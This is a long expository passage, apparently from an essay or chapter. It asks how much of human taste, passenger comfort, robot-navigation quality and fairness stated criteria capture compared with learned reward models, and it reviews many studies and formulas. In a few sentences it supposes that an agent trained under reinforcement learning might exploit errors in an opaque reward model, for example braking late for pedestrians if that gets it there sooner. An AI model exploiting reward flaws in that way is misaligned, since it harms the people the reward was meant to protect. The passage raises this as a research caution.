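They estimated what a longer search would have found with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If almost every animal in a trap is of a species already on the list, the list is nearly complete. Let $g$ be the AUC gained in the last round of searching and $\mu$ the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. The value still to be found is then at most about

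$$\frac{g\,\mu}{1-\mu}$$

which is what a series of further rounds would add if each gained $\mu$ times as much as the one before. If the last round gained 0.004 and half its proposals were new, another 0.004 remains. If nine in ten were new, 0.036 remains.

For the story votes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. More criteria of the same kind would barely narrow the gap. This estimate assumes that a search finds valuable criteria before minor ones, so it could miss a rare criterion of great value. Spangher and colleagues tested the estimated limit on further gains by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 points, and the later gains never exceeded it.

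Five tasks, including citations, still had room for more than 0.05 of improvement. Another of the five was identifying a television programme's favourite jokes in a hashtag game. The first set of rubrics scored 0.529 on this task, barely better than guessing, and a longer search raised the score to 0.703. Anyone who had stopped after the first set would have attributed nearly all of the staff's taste to tacit knowledge, although much of it could be put into words and nobody had yet done so.

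Other attempts to improve the rubrics had little effect. Optimising the wording added at most 0.05 on any task, and an ideal judge would move the results by at most about 0.03. More flexible ways of combining the scores made no difference. For stories, the rubric scores could only partly reproduce the full model's ranking (rank correlation 0.56), and the part they could not reproduce accounted for 85% of the gap. The full model was therefore using information that the rubric scores did not contain.

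### Cues that were not taste

A model may use something beyond the stated criteria without having learned what readers value. For each of thirteen tasks, Spangher and colleagues listed suspect cues, features that predict people's choices without being part of the quality being judged. On a mathematics forum, for example, an answer gets more votes if it was posted first. The list for stories had 70 entries, including choppy paragraphing, the number of blank lines and the number of dialogue marks. The researchers then estimated how much of the full model's score the cues could predict and subtracted that amount.

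For stories this brought the full model from 0.792 down to 0.737. The articulated share becomes

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.737-0.5}=\frac{0.165}{0.237}\approx70\%$$

so the unexplained part shrinks from 43% to 30%. The subtraction is harsh on the full model, because a longer story can also be a better one, and removing length then removes some real quality. A gentler method is to give the cues to the rubrics instead. That raises the rubrics to about 0.69, and the full model still adds 0.099, which leaves about 34% unexplained. By either method, something between a fifth and a third of the apparent tacit share was spurious, and most of it survived.

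After the subtraction, the full model still scored above the rubrics in only three of the thirteen tasks: stories, citations and agreement among people commenting on government rules. In the last of these, the difference was too small to be meaningful. For citations, the articulated share rose from 58% to 82%. In the other ten tasks, including votes for jokes and mathematics answers, the full model fell to the rubrics' level or below.

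Spangher and colleagues regard these ten results as uninformative because the method deliberately removes too much. In three tasks, subtracting randomly shuffled cues caused between 42% and 73% of the drop, so much of the drop in those tasks was an artefact. This is a fair reason to think the gap may exist, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in those tasks is taste. In two other tasks, about which answers won a bounty on question-and-answer sites, the full model added only 0.013 and 0.006 beyond rubrics and cues together.

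Suspect cues for paper acceptance at a machine learning conference included English grammar mistakes and a link to public code in the abstract. These cues alone predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.690, compared with 0.668 for the rubrics. A reward function trained on these decisions would probably learn to favour fluent English, which would match what reviewers accept.

No statistical test can settle whether fluent English is part of a good paper. The tests Spangher and colleagues used can show that a feature is linked to people's choices through a suspect channel. For example, their audit detected a footnote mark they had added to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. But their final step was to ask a language model whether the feature measures the quality of the work or only its circumstances, which they describe as a decision about what quality means. An engineer trying to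 separate comfort from its proxies faces the same decision. If passengers rate rides higher on sunny days, she must decide whether sunshine is part of comfort before she can say whether her model has learned the wrong thing.

### What the remainder might be

Two people read 50 texts per task that the full model had scored high and the rubrics had scored low, and described what the texts had in common. They found clear writing, twists and, in about a fifth of the texts, a quality that depends on comparison with other work, mainly novelty. These qualities are easy to name but hard to define further. Adding what the readers had noticed closed no more than 0.025 of the gap.

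Novelty also suggests a simpler explanation for some of the gap. A judge that reads one story at a time cannot tell that forty others used the same idea that month, while the full model has trained on thousands of stories. Spangher and colleagues count this knowledge as part of what a newcomer absorbs by joining a field, but it could equally be ordinary information that the rubric judge lacked.

Gaps were wider where more people took part in each decision, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks, and votes by a whole community were the hardest to put into words. Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would predict this if large groups share standards that change too often for anyone to write down. The evidence is thin because the fields also differ in many other ways. In a related search for explanations, the researchers tested about forty properties of the fields, and they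 warn that no single correlation from that search would survive a correction for so many attempts.

The remainder affects which texts a model picks. When the full model and the rubric model picked different items from a group, the full model matched people's choice 4.4 times as often as the rubric model for citations, and 1.5 times as often for stories.

The researchers also used both models to choose from pools of mostly machine-written stories. For one prompt about a necromancer, the story ranked first by the rubrics was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had full marks for escalation and payoff. The full model ranked first a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice. Each model placed the other's top choice around tenth out of 22. The researchers didn't ask readers which story was better, so this part of the study shows that the two standards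 select different writing, but not which readers would prefer.

Spangher and colleagues also did not train an agent on either model, leaving that experiment to future work. Choosing from a small pool applies only mild pressure compared with reinforcement learning. Under reinforcement learning, the part of the full model that no rubric can reproduce might steer a language model towards better stories, but it might also contain the exploitable errors, because nobody can inspect it.

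The researchers also don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They found a gap between two kinds of model, and they support tacit knowledge as the explanation by ruling out others one at a time. Most tasks have only one recorded outcome per text, so the researchers cannot separate shared standards from differences between individual raters. Some outcomes are also poor measures of preference, since citation counts reflect attention as well as merit.

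This evidence applies to rides and robots only by analogy. With stories, the full model receives exactly the text that the voters read. A passenger also responds to sway, noise and the view through the windscreen, and a log records only some of this. The part of her ratings that stated criteria and simple formulas don't explain could therefore be larger than in votes for stories, while the portion of it that a model can learn could be smaller.

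### When the raters work from a checklist

How much of a rating is unstated also depends on what the raters were told to do. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Waymo collected ratings for 4,021 short recordings of rare and difficult traffic situations. The road scenes in which outside annotators had trouble judging motion from a picture come from this dataset. At a critical moment in a recording, trained raters chose three possible paths for the next five seconds and scored each from 0 to 10.

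The scores look like overall impressions, but the instructions make them closer to a sum. Each path starts with 10 points. The rater takes off 2 for each fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or for inefficient driving. If a path has several faults at once, the rater may take off more at her own discretion. With $m$ major faults, $n$ minor ones and a discretionary deduction $d$, the score is

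$$s = 10-2m-n-d$$

The passenger gave a 3 to the smooth ride that passed parked lorries at thirty centimetres, and an 8 to the ride that left a metre and a half. A Waymo rater who counted the closer pass as a near miss, and found nothing else wrong, would give that ride an 8, because the instructions deduct two points for a near miss. The passenger's fear lowered her score by five. A learner that predicted Waymo's scores perfectly would have learned Waymo's two-point deduction.

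Raters still have to judge what counts as a near miss and whether braking was necessary, and the discretionary deductions follow no published rule. If a rater counts each of the five listed kinds of fault once, those deductions can't take a path's score below 2, so a lower score requires discretionary deductions or repeated faults. But the list barely covers comfort, apart from sudden braking, and it omits sway. Unlike passengers, the raters also had a tool that showed them what other road users did next.

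A checklist makes sense for a safety benchmark, where raters should agree and the company should be able to explain a low score, but it makes the scores nearly useless as evidence about tacit values. If five written criteria predicted 95% of the variation in the scores, that would only show that the raters had followed their instructions.

The same holds for agents trained on such scores. Xu and colleagues report that a driving program called Poutine was trained by reinforcement learning with the dataset's Rater Feedback Score as its reward. It scored 7.99 on that measure, against 7.56 for AutoVLA, a similar program trained on its distance from the recorded path. The two programs also learned from different driving data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. Poutine was also tested on the same score it was trained on, and that score comes largely from a written list. An agent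 can evidently learn from ratings of driving, but this result cannot show whether Poutine learned anything that Waymo had not already put into words.

A single overall score, like the slider rating in the robot-navigation study, leaves more room than a checklist for what raters cannot state. A checklist may even change the judgement itself, if it affects raters as giving reasons affected the students in the jam experiment. Spangher and colleagues prefer decisions that people made for their own purposes, partly because people who know researchers are watching tend to fall back on preferences they can explain. But records of such decisions also contain cues such as posting time, answer position and fashionable vocabulary, and the researchers had to identify and remove dozens of them afterwards. An engineer who collects her own ratings can prevent some of this by varying the order of the rides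 and the time of day.

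## Comfort: how much of it smooth motion and distance explain

Before collecting her own ratings, the engineer could check whether she needs them. If a formula for smooth driving already predicts how comfortable passengers feel, she can write that formula into the car's reward and skip the ratings. Many people who build driving programs do this.

### Comfort as a set of limits

*Learning Accurate, Comfortable and Human-like Driving* (2019) trains a driving model to avoid abrupt changes in speed and steering. Researchers had proposed several kinds of comfort, including how safe a ride seems and how much control passengers have. Because some of these are "hard to quantify", the paper focuses on motion comfort, which it links mainly to jerk.

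*PADriver* (2025) also uses tables of acceleration and jerk to assess comfort. It reports near-zero jerk for its own driving modes and positive jerk for a rival program. If these are signed averages, as the word "positive" suggests, they are almost useless for measuring comfort. Average jerk is the change in acceleration from start to finish divided by the time, so it is close to zero for any ride that starts and ends at a steady speed, however much the car lurches in between.

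Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, wrote a reward for a car approaching traffic lights. The car can speed up by at most 2 m/s² and brake by at most 4 m/s². For an acceleration $a$ and a jerk $j$, the comfort part of the reward at each time step is

$$-0.3\sqrt{\frac{|a|}{a_{\text{lim}}}}\;-\;2\left(\frac{|j|}{150}\right)^{1/4}$$

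where $a_{\text{lim}}$ is 4 for braking and 2 for speeding up. The 150 is the jerk, in m/s³, of a car that goes from full braking to full acceleration in one time step of 0.04 seconds. Jerk dominates this formula. The hardest braking the car can do costs 0.3 points, and a jerk of only 0.08 m/s³ costs the same.

Kumar and colleagues reward the car for keeping a sensible gap, which at 15 m/s is 24.5 metres. They mention that following too closely may make passengers uncomfortable, but they count the gap as part of efficiency. Their agent therefore has some protection against smooth tailgating, even though smooth tailgating would still count as comfortable under their definition.

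*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes uncomfortable driving impossible instead of penalising it. Ten times a second, the method works out which actions would keep the car's acceleration and jerk within set limits, and the driving program can choose only from those. The five limits cover speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, lengthwise jerk and sideways jerk. They come from an earlier metric with several profiles, including a "normal" one that uses thresholds for seated passengers and an "aggressive" one that uses the extremes of observed human driving.

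Without limits, the agents exceeded even the aggressive profile in more than a quarter of time steps, and jerk reached about 46 times the limit in the worst case. The table shows how the best method for enforcing the limits affected driving.

| Limits | Agents that reached their goal | Agents that collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Aggressive | 96.9% | 1.7% |
| Normal | 92.7% | 2.3% |

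Rothenhäusler and colleagues say the aggressive limits did little harm to performance. That is fair if performance means reaching the goal, but the collision rate more than tripled. They respond that the agents without the limits avoided crashes with last-second swerves that no passenger would accept.

The limited agents also drove close to the limits, so a car can have almost no comfort violations and still be unpleasant for most of the ride. Under the aggressive profile, they sped up or braked harder than the normal profile permits in about 74% of time steps. Their reward covered things like collisions and reaching the goal, so it did not encourage them to drive more gently than the limits required.

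### Which motion people mind

In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) say that an international standard for adaptive cruise control allows braking of up to 3.5 or 5 m/s², depending on speed, but gives no empirical grounds for these values. They ran an experiment to learn what people find uncomfortable.

Twenty-three university staff and students sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. Each felt 136 short pushes forwards, backwards or sideways, with peak acceleration from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. Participants rated each push's discomfort with a number, using 100 for an average push. Afterwards they matched their numbers to seven grades from "excellent" to "terrible", so the researchers could put everyone's ratings on the same scale.

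Acceleration predicted discomfort much better than jerk did. Stronger acceleration felt worse to 22 of the 23 people. In the model fitted to the whole group, each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration made a forward push 2.3 grades worse and a sideways push about 3 grades worse, while each extra 1 m/s³ of jerk made a push 0.05 grades better. Across the whole range tested, acceleration added 3.7 grades of discomfort to a forward push, and jerk reduced it by 0.7 grades.

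It seems odd that people would prefer more jerk, but in this experiment a push with more jerk was also shorter. For the smoothest pushes, which followed a sine wave, the duration was

$$T=\frac{2\pi A}{J}$$

where $A$ is peak acceleration and $J$ is peak jerk. At a peak of 0.75 m/s², a push with a jerk of 4 m/s³ lasted 1.2 seconds and one with a jerk of 15 m/s³ lasted 0.3 seconds. Some participants said that the short pushes were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and colleagues did not test the sudden onset of an emergency stop, and they don't rule out that high jerk makes discomfort worse.

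Participants also differed in how they responded to jerk. More of it made pushes worse for six of them and better for twelve. A reward function fitted to the group's average would give jerk almost no weight, which would be wrong for many of the people who supplied the ratings.

Kumar and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason to reduce jerk, although its average result suggests the opposite. They also gave jerk far more weight than acceleration. In their formula, a jerk about a twelfth of the smallest that participants felt gets the same penalty as the hardest braking. The formula's shape partly offsets this weighting. If jerk quadruples, the penalty at each time step rises by only about 40%, while a push with the same peak acceleration lasts a quarter as long. The more abrupt push therefore gets a smaller total penalty, which agrees with most of the participants, apparently by accident.

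Jerk is also hard to measure. Researchers calculate it from changes in recorded acceleration, which magnifies noise, so they usually smooth the recording with a filter first. De Winkel and colleagues describe a study of Swedish trains in which the threshold for uncomfortable sideways jerk was 0.42 m/s³ with one filter and 1.18 m/s³ with another. A limit on jerk therefore means little unless the engineer also specifies the filter.

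De Winkel and colleagues estimated from the ratings that a forward push feels "so-so" at up to 1.23 m/s² and "terrible" above 2.12 m/s². Kumar and colleagues allow braking of 4 m/s², nearly twice the "terrible" threshold. But that threshold is an extrapolation, because it is slightly above the strongest push anyone felt. Participants also said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself, so passengers who can see a red light ahead may tolerate harder braking.

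Acceleration, jerk, direction and the shape of the push together accounted for about 75% of the variation in a typical person's scores. That is high, but the experiment left out the road, the traffic and any reason for the car's movements. The other 25% could be noise. Nobody felt the same push twice during the main test, so the data can't show how much of that 25% would recur if a person scored the same pushes again.

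### Bends, gaps and an open road

In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2024) had participants experience three automated driving styles in a moving simulator, on 24 varied sections of UK road. Two styles imitated human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third was machine-like. For each section, the researchers took the largest value of each measure of the car's motion and of its distance from things around it, then tested which of these values were associated with participants' comfort ratings.

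Sideways and turning motion had clear effects on comfort, while speeding up and braking mattered less. In *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving* (Peng, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same questions, only one measure of forward motion was associated with comfort. This fits de Winkel and colleagues' experiment, in which participants disliked sideways pushes more strongly. It is also a problem for any comfort formula that covers only speeding up and braking.

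Participants had also driven the same route themselves, and they found the automated ride more comfortable when its speed, forward jerk and position in the lane were closer to their own. So the smoothest possible braking may not be the most comfortable for someone who brakes briskly. But the thesis also reports that matching a person's own sideways jerk might make the ride worse, and that thrill-seekers, like other participants, found the defensive style most comfortable.

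These are correlations. On a sharp bend the car leans, turns and comes closer to the verge all at once, and the passenger may worry that it will leave the road. That worry could explain some of the link between sideways motion and discomfort. Sideways motion would then be a proxy too, though a better one than jerk.

### What passengers talk about

Experts have linked comfort to more than smooth motion and distance. Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, held a workshop with experts because little was known about what influences comfort or how to measure it. The experts' framework has a physical layer, which includes forces, vibration, noise and temperature, and a psychological layer, which includes trust, perceived safety and whether the car does what passengers expect.

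In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) then took 27 people over 60 on a 20-minute ride around Delft in what seemed to be a self-driving van and asked them about their comfort. A human driver sat hidden behind a partition, and the passengers watched the road on screens.

Sixteen passengers talked about the distance to other road users and ten about speeding up or braking. Many praised the van for reacting early to larger vehicles or to pedestrians who were about to cross. Some were more comfortable because they knew the route. Others relied on the safety driver, and one said she would have been less comfortable without him, even though his absence would not change the van's acceleration, jerk or distance from anything.

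Nine passengers reported some discomfort but called the ride comfortable overall. The van bounced over speed bumps, and one man felt a little dizzy from the screens. For these passengers, a score for the whole ride would measure something different from a score for the motion. If the engineer asked only "how comfortable was it?", she might not know which score she had collected.

These counts show what passengers mentioned, not how much each thing affected them. The researchers had asked them to pay attention to the driving style, and people often give plausible but wrong reasons for their feelings. The drivers also had instructions to drive smoothly and keep large distances, so the passengers had few bad moments to compare with good ones.

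A jerk formula leaves out much of what matters to passengers, but the interviews show that passengers can put a good deal of it into words. This weakens the argument that what the formula misses must be tacit. An engineer could add the gap, the timing of the braking and the route's familiarity to her list of criteria without collecting any ratings. To show that comfort is tacit, she would need to find some part of it that the longer list still leaves out.

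It may be harder to state how these criteria combine. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier study by Carlowitz and others in which passengers generally preferred gentle braking, but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. This resembles the case of the child who steps into the road.

### The same braking with and without a pedestrian

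van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, tested the effect of a pedestrian without relying on anyone's explanation. They recorded a real car on an airfield as it took a bend and stopped at a stop sign, once in a calm style and once in a more dynamic one. They then replayed these movements in a simulator to 32 people, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing at the sign and sometimes without. The accelerations were identical with and without the pedestrian, apart from how long the car stood still. Participants turned a knob throughout the ride to show their comfort from 0 to 10.

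The pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort in the calm style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style. A formula based only on acceleration and jerk cannot reproduce this, because it gives the same motion the same score whether or not a pedestrian is there. Subtracting a fixed number of points for a pedestrian doesn't work either, because the pedestrian's effect depends on the style.

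Van Elburg and colleagues explain the result in terms of risk, which depends on how likely something is to go wrong and how bad it would be. Late braking makes a failure to stop seem more likely, and a person in the road makes that failure far more serious. When the car braked early, some participants said seeing it stop for the pedestrian increased their trust.

Expectations can also change how people experience the motion. Before the final four rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might now hit the pedestrian. One participant found the dynamic ride more aggressive than before and was surprised to learn that it was the same ride.

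The experiment covers only one stop sign and two recorded drives, and the researchers removed inconsistent ratings partly by inspecting the graphs. But because the motion was the same, the result is still the best evidence here that comfort depends on more than smoothness.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the knob's position from five seconds of data, which makes this the closest of these passenger studies to a learned reward function. With acceleration as its only input, the network's predictions for data held back from training were off by 1.33 points on average. When the researchers left one participant out of training at a time, the predictions correlated significantly with that person's ratings in all 14 cases.

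Despite this apparent success, the network cannot have learned how the pedestrian affects comfort. Until the car stops, the network receives the same accelerations whether or not anyone is crossing, so it has to predict the same comfort. The held-out data came from the same rides as the training data, and most of the variation in comfort followed the bend and the braking, so the prediction error alone would not show an engineer that her model ignored people in the road.

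Giving the network the missing information, the time to a possible collision, did not help. This input changed only when the pedestrian was in view. With it, the network fitted its training data more closely but did worse on new data, with an average error of 1.43 points compared with 1.35 without it. There were only two patterns of approach to learn from, one for each style. Giving a learner the relevant quantity helps only if the rated rides vary enough to show how that quantity affects the ratings.

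Watching passengers' faces would have been worse than asking for ratings, because a car trained to produce happy faces might have learned to brake late for pedestrians. In the dynamic ride with the pedestrian, software detected no reaction in 15 of the 24 faces it could analyse. Eight of the nine people who did react looked happy, and fear was never the main expression.

### Robots that pass people

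We might expect distance to matter more than smoothness to a pedestrian, who doesn't feel a robot's acceleration. We can compare the two because Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues checked the scores from SN26, the robot-navigation network described earlier, and from common hand-written measures against human ratings.

| Measure | Linear correlation with ratings | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
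| Most people within 0.4 metres of the robot | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with objects | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Total change of direction | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Distance to the nearest person has almost no linear correlation with the ratings but a moderate rank correlation. This could mean that an extra half metre matters a lot when the robot is close and hardly at all when it is across the room, or a few extreme values could be producing the pattern. Either way, a reward that grew steadily with distance would poorly describe what raters wanted.

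SN26 accounts for about 64% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 17% for the best single measure. But the network receives nearly all of these measures as inputs, so this compares one measure with a combination of them. A simple weighted sum of the same measures would be a fairer comparison, and Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues don't report one. Without it, we can't tell whether SN26 learned something that no formula captures or only combined familiar quantities well.

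The raters were also a selected group. Of the 49 people who took part, the researchers excluded 15 who hadn't answered all the control questions and another 12 who contradicted themselves or disagreed with the group. People who agree with one another are easier to predict, so the figure of 0.80 might be lower for the public.

Individual raters are still noisy. On a scale from 0 to 1, SN26's predictions were off by 0.16 on average for single ratings, but by only 0.05 for the average of many people's ratings on the control videos, which were not in its training data. This suggests that much of its error on single ratings came from differences between raters, and that it had learned to predict the average rating fairly well.

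To see which inputs mattered, the researchers retrained the network without one group of them at a time. Removing information about collisions, intrusions into people's space or success in reaching the goal raised the average error from 0.160 to about 0.19. Removing speed and acceleration raised it only to 0.165. That doesn't prove smooth motion is unimportant, since the network could still work out speed from the robot's changing position. But the inputs that mattered most are ones people could easily have listed.

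The network's scores also depend on the robot's task. When the robot is looking for a fire extinguisher, the slowest runs score close to zero, and passing near people lowers the score less than usual. When it is carrying samples of a deadly virus, speed lowers the score more, and a wider gap scores better. This looks like the kind of sensitivity to context that a fixed rule would miss.

However, the first judgement about what each errand requires came from a language model. Before scoring a run, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate the errand from 0 to 100 on questions such as how far the robot should stay from people. SN26 used these numbers as inputs, and human ratings taught it how much weight to give them. Nobody rated the runs in this demonstration, so the claim that the scores match human expectations is the researchers' own assessment. On the test data, removing the inputs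 for urgency raised the error by only 0.002.

In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared ratings with measurements. They recorded 24 runs of a real robot moving around people and showed overhead animations of the runs to 70 participants, who rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how well it anticipated collisions. Measures of distance correlated with every rating except smoothness. In some runs, the robot had extra instructions to keep away from people, which partly built a link between distance and good behaviour into the runs.

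Smoothness was the hardest quality to measure. Trepella and colleagues expected the robot's total change of direction to capture it, but only the time taken to reach the goal correlated with it consistently. Their eleven measures did not include jerk or acceleration, the quantities an engineer would try first. That omission, rather than a tacit standard of smoothness, may explain why the measures captured it so poorly.

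They also looked for the set of measures that best reproduced people's judgements. They split the 24 runs into two groups by their ratings, then again by the measures, and calculated how well the two splits matched. Their index is 1 for identical splits and about 0 for a match no better than chance. With all eleven measures, the index was −0.04. They then tried all 2,047 possible sets of measures. The best set, which reached 0.54, combined the robot's average speed, its distance from people, the time it spent close to them, and an estimate of how much it disturbed their movement.

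A good match can occur by luck when so many sets of measures are tried on so few runs. Suppose the ratings split the runs into groups of 12 and 12, and the measures split them into 11 and 13. An index of 0.54 then means that 21 of the 24 runs fall into matching groups. A random split would match that well about once in 1,550 attempts, so 2,047 independent attempts would probably produce at least one such match. The sets are not independent because they share many measures, so a lucky match is less likely than this. Trepella and colleagues also found that distance and speed each correlated with the ratings when tested alone. Even so, testing whether the winning set works would require new runs.

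### From predicting comfort to driving for it

None of these researchers trained a car or a robot on the ratings they collected. The passenger studies show that comfort depends on more than low jerk, and that acceleration, bends, gaps and the reason for braking can also matter. They don't show what a model would learn from the ratings, since a network can predict them well without recognizing that the car braked for a pedestrian.

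Training an agent with the acceleration-only network as its reward could reveal that omission. The agent would have no reason to brake earlier for a person than for an empty stop sign. If late braking helped it arrive sooner, it might brake late for both.

The studies also don't show whether passengers' ratings contain anything the passengers couldn't state. Van Elburg and colleagues' participants took each ride twice and mostly gave similar comfort ratings both times. But the rides came from two recorded drives with one pedestrian, so a short written rule could cover nearly everything that varied. To find out whether the ratings contain anything such a rule misses, the engineer would need rides that differ in their gaps, timing and reasons for braking.

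## Fairness: where equal splits and people's judgements part

An engineer who wants an agent to divide things fairly can also write a formula instead of using human ratings. Most formulas in use need only a list of what each party ended up with. Equal shares usually score highest when the amount to divide is fixed.

### Scoring a list of payoffs

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, describe the usual approach. They write the payoffs of $n$ agents as a list $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ and choose a function that turns the list into one number, with higher numbers for fairer divisions. Three common choices are

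$$F_{\text{var}}=-\frac1n\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)^2\qquad F_{\min}=\min_i z_i\qquad F_\alpha=\sum_i\frac{z_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

$F_{\text{var}}$ is minus the variance, as in *DECAF*. $F_{\min}$, known as maximin, counts only the smallest payoff. $F_\alpha$ is α-fairness, which equals the total payoff when $\alpha=0$. As $\alpha$ rises, gains to those with small payoffs count for more. At $\alpha=1$, the natural logarithm of $z_i$ replaces the fraction.

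Here are the scores for three ways of paying two people, with $\alpha=1$ in the last column.

| Payoffs | Minus the variance | Maximin | α-fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | −9 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 12 and 6 | −9 | 6 | 4.28 |

All three formulas score 5 and 5 above 8 and 2. But the variance formula gives 12 and 6 the same score as 8 and 2, although both people get more than they would from an equal split of ten. Researchers therefore usually combine variance with the total payoff $U$, as in $(1-\lambda)\,U+\lambda F$. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, 12 and 6 scores higher than 5 and 5, by 7.2 to 6. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the equal split scores higher, by 5 to 4.5. The engineer has to choose $\lambda$ herself, because the formula doesn't determine it.

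Kumar and Yeoh list impartiality among the properties that designers may want. An impartial formula gives the same score if two agents swap payoffs. That seems right when nothing distinguishes the agents. But if one person did all the work, the formula still gives the same score whether she gets 8 and the other person gets 2, or the reverse.

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, built equal shares into the reward of each agent separately. If $u_i$ is what agent $i$ has received per time step so far and $\bar u$ is the average over all agents, its reward is

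$$\hat r_i=\frac{\bar u/c}{\varepsilon+|u_i/\bar u-1|}$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For a given average, an agent that has received twice that average loses as much reward as one that has received nothing. Jiang and Lu prove that if every agent learns the best policy for this reward, they use all the available resources and divide them equally.

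In one of their tests, four programs compete for a grid square that only one can occupy at a time. When each program pursued only its own reward, one got most of the time on the square and another got none. Equal turns are hard to object to here because the programs are identical and none has done anything to deserve more, conditions that are much less common among people.

Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, used a looser standard. Pairs of people played Tetris together while an algorithm decided who controlled the next seven pieces. It learned which player was better and favoured that player, but guaranteed each at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns. Weaker players guaranteed 33% trusted the system more than those guaranteed 25%. Median team scores rose under the fairer rules, although the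 researchers had expected them to fall. But trust isn't a judgement of fairness, and the designers still chose the minimum shares.

### An 8/2 split from both sides

These formulas rate a division from nowhere in particular. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for how a person feels about a division that she is part of. She likes money, dislikes having less than others, and also dislikes having more, though no more strongly than having less. If $x_i$ is her payoff, her satisfaction is

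$$U_i=x_i-\frac{a_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\frac{b_i}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

The weight $a_i$ measures her envy and $b_i$ her guilt. Take two people who both have $a=0.5$ and $b=0.25$. If they split ten coins 5/5, there is no gap and each has a satisfaction of 5. If they split them 8/2, the gap is 6, so the results are

$$8-0.25\times6=6.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2-0.5\times6=-1$$

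The person with 8 coins feels some guilt but still prefers the unequal split to 5/5. She would prefer 5/5 only if her guilt weight were above 0.5. The person with 2 would rather both had nothing, which would give her a satisfaction of 0. The two have the same attitude to inequality but would rate the same division very differently.

Jiang and Lu trained some of their comparison agents on a reward of this form. It models people more realistically than variance does, but, like variance, it takes only payoffs as input.

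### One offer, four rejection rates

Fehr and Schmidt's formula explains why people turn down money in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If she accepts, they split it as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but responders often reject offers below a quarter of the total. Under the formula, a responder rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 if her envy weight is above one third.

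Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether envy of this kind is enough. They gave the proposer only two offers to choose from. One was always 8/2 (8 for the proposer, 2 for the responder), and the other changed from game to game. How often responders rejected 8/2 depended on what the alternative was.

Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students, who played as responders in all four games. In a second version, with 45 students, the proposer did not choose the offer, so responders could not infer the proposer's intentions from an 8/2 split.

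| What the proposer could have offered instead of 8/2 | Rejected 8/2 when the proposer chose | Rejected 8/2 when the proposer didn't choose |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 33% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 15% |
| Nothing else (8/2 only) | 14% | 22% |

Rejection rates vary between studies. When the proposer's alternative was 10/0, 9% of responders rejected 8/2 in Falk and colleagues' experiment, while almost 28% did in another replication. But in each experiment, people rejected 8/2 most often when the proposer could have offered half.

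No function of the payoffs alone can produce this pattern. In every game, accepting leads to 8 and 2 and refusing leads to 0 and 0. For any such function $f$, the values $f(8,2)$ and $f(0,0)$ are therefore the same in all four games, so a responder who follows $f$ makes the same choice each time. If her choices were somewhat random, her chance of rejecting would still be the same in every game. If responders had different functions, the very envious might reject all four offers while others accepted them all, but the group's rejection rate would still not change from game to game.

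The students didn't behave like this. Thirty of the 50 rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5, and 7 rejected it when there was no alternative. So at least 23 refused the offer in one game and accepted it in the other, though the money was the same.

This is partly because responders judge the proposer. Offering 8/2 looks greedy when 5/5 was possible and almost generous when the alternative was 10/0. When the proposer had no choice, the rejection rate for 8/2 with 5/5 as the alternative fell from 60% to 37%. That is still well above the 15% with 10/0 as the alternative, so people seem to compare an outcome with what might have happened, even if nobody is to blame for it. Güney and Newell conclude that intentions and outcomes both matter, but intentions matter more.

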